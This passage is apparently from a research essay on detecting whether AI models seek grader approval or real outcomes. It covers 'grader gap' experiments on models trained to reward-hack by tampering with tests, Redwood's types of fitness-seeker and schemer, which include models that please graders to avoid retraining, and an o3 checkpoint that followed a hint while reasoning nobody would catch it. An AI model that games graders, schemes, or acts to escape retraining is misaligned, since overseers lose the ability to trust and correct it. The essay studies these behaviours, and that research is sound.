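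The model based on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, had an average grader gap of 86 percentage points on comprehensions, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The model based on Kimi K2.5, another open model, had a gap of 15 points, compared with 2 for the unmodified version. Redwood had already judged that the first model picked up reward hacking more strongly. The documents never mentioned the test files, so training that rewarded one kind of tampering seems to have made the models more responsive to graders in general.

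This check covers models whose training rewarded tampering openly. It doesn't show how large a gap to expect from a model that never tampered, and the unmodified gpt-oss-120b already had a gap of 33 points.

A second check gave mixed results. Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method correctly identified each version's aim. On the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader. They attribute this to weak training and to the original model's existing lean toward the grader, which is plausible, since the training did move the gap toward the user. But someone who had only that version and did not know its aim could conclude that it aimed to please the grader. Comparing a model before and after training seems safer than relying on a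 single gap.

A gap of zero is also hard to interpret. The researchers had to revise their documents and training many times before the method worked reliably, and models that could state the new facts when asked sometimes failed to use them in a task. On an unfamiliar model, a zero could mean that the model doesn't seek reward or that it never came to believe the new facts. The rise over training comes from a single run of one model family.

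### Several goals behind one gap

Even a large and reliable gap doesn't show why the model sides with the grader. Højmark and colleagues say that their definition doesn't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that uses approval to protect another goal, for example by avoiding retraining. Both do what they believe the grader rewards while someone is grading.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay by Alex Mallen, adds further candidates. A *reward-on-the-episode seeker* wants a high reward in the current episode. A *return-on-the-action seeker* wants the strongest possible reinforcement for its current action, which in basic reinforcement learning depends on the discounted sum of later rewards:

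$$G_t=r_t+\gamma r_{t+1}+\gamma^2r_{t+2}+\cdots.$$

Language models usually get one reward at the end of an episode. Without discounting, $G_t$ then equals that reward at every step, so the two goals lead to the same behavior. The behavior can differ if the developer adds a separate approval score to each action, because an agent with the second goal would pursue the score for its current action even if that lowered the other scores.

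A *deployment influence seeker* wants developers to choose it for use, and it would give up reward if that helped. In ordinary training, high reward usually gets a model chosen, so this seeker would also favor what the grader rewards.

The essay proposes "honest tests" to tell some of these apart. Developers would truthfully offer a model control of its own weights and training process in an isolated container, and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. In theory, a reward-on-the-episode seeker takes the offer even if the developers then decide not to use the model. An influence seeker declines, and so does a schemer, which behaves well in training to gain power later. But the model may not believe the offer, and training it to pass such tests could make it more suspicious. Redwood Research presents these types of model as idealized cases and expects real models to have mixed motives.

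Researchers have disagreed about which case the late o3 checkpoint fits. Some readers took it to be only a reward-on-the-episode seeker and therefore less worrying. In a comment on *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a researcher who had worked on it replied, "we can't tell what it is." Another commenter objected that following such an obvious hint works much like an honest test, since a schemer would be foolish to reveal itself for so little. The researcher answered that training had never penalized the model for looking misaligned, so it had little reason to think that following the hint could hurt it. The model also often reasoned that nobody would catch it, or that the developers intended it to follow the hint.

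The objection has some force against a model that plans carefully around its developers. But a model that has learned "go for the reward" as a habit that serves some further aim may follow the hint without thinking about that aim. The odd number is then compatible with either motive.

### Whether there is a goal to find

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) reject the assumption that researchers can objectively measure a system's goal. They criticize, among other things, a definition by MacDermott and colleagues, which treats a system as directed toward a goal to the extent that the goal predicts its behavior.

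The main objection to behavioral evidence is that no amount of it can settle how specifically to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and a researcher can always add another condition to the description.

Another objection to looking for goals inside a network is that two systems can pursue the same goal by different internal means, so there may be no common pattern to find. To illustrate this, the researchers who raise the objection trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two artificial tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from the weights which task each network had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance.

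This experiment only weakly supports such a broad claim. The networks sorted data points into two classes and never chose actions in a world. The classifiers also took raw weights as input, while researchers who look for goals often examine a network's activity as it runs. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the failure might come from the kinds of classifier they used.

The objection about description is harder to answer, but the near and far goal areas require only two hypotheses that predict different choices, not a complete description of the agent's goal. If an agent goes to the far area when it believes the near sensor is dead, and stays near when it believes the near area crushes diamonds, "it pursues the signal" predicts its behavior and "it pursues delivered diamonds" doesn't, even if neither describes its goal exactly. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of this kind can be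 useful in practice if researchers state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings.

### Agents with no beliefs about a grader

The contrastive method relies on a language model's ability to learn facts by reading and apply them elsewhere, which small gridworld agents lack. As *Physics of RL* points out, a model can learn to earn high reward without representing reward. In the extreme case, it has only memorized a table of good actions, so it has no belief about the sensor for a researcher to change.

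The method carries over best to a planner with a learned model of its world, because the researcher can edit the model's predictions. The researcher edits one copy to predict no sensor reading after a near delivery, and another to predict the usual reading but no surviving diamond. The counterpart of the grader gap is the rate of near deliveries in the second copy minus the rate in the first. It is 1 for a signal-directed agent, −1 for an outcome-directed agent and 0 for a routine. A zero could again mean that the edits had no effect on the agent's choices, so the researcher should also try an edit that ought to change any planner's route, such as adding a predicted wall.

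An ordinary Q-learning agent would give a misleading result. To teach it that the near sensor is dead, the researcher would have to let it keep learning while it delivers diamonds there for no reward. Its value estimate for near deliveries would fall until it went to the far area instead. This would happen whatever had guided the agent before, because the update uses only the reward signal, so the experiment would show only the learning rule, which the researcher already knew.

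Even when the policy is frozen, the researcher can change what the agent sees, as Déletang and colleagues did with the floor. Suppose each goal area has room for one diamond and has a lamp that lights when its sensor detects a diamond. In training, full areas are always lit and empty ones always dark, and the agent learns to bring its diamond to the empty, dark one. For the test, the researcher swaps the lamps so that the full area is dark and the empty one is lit. An agent that heads for the full area is following the lamps, and one that heads for the empty area is following the diamonds.

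An agent can follow the lamps without being signal-directed, because it may treat a lit lamp as evidence that an area is full, much as a driver trusts a fuel gauge without caring about the needle. The researcher can check this by hiding the diamonds in some episodes and leaving them visible in others. An agent that uses the lamps only as evidence should rely on them less when it can see the diamonds, provided it has learned to recognize a full area by sight. If an agent follows the lamps just as closely in both cases, it might be pursuing the signal, or it might have learned only the rule "walk to the dark lamp."
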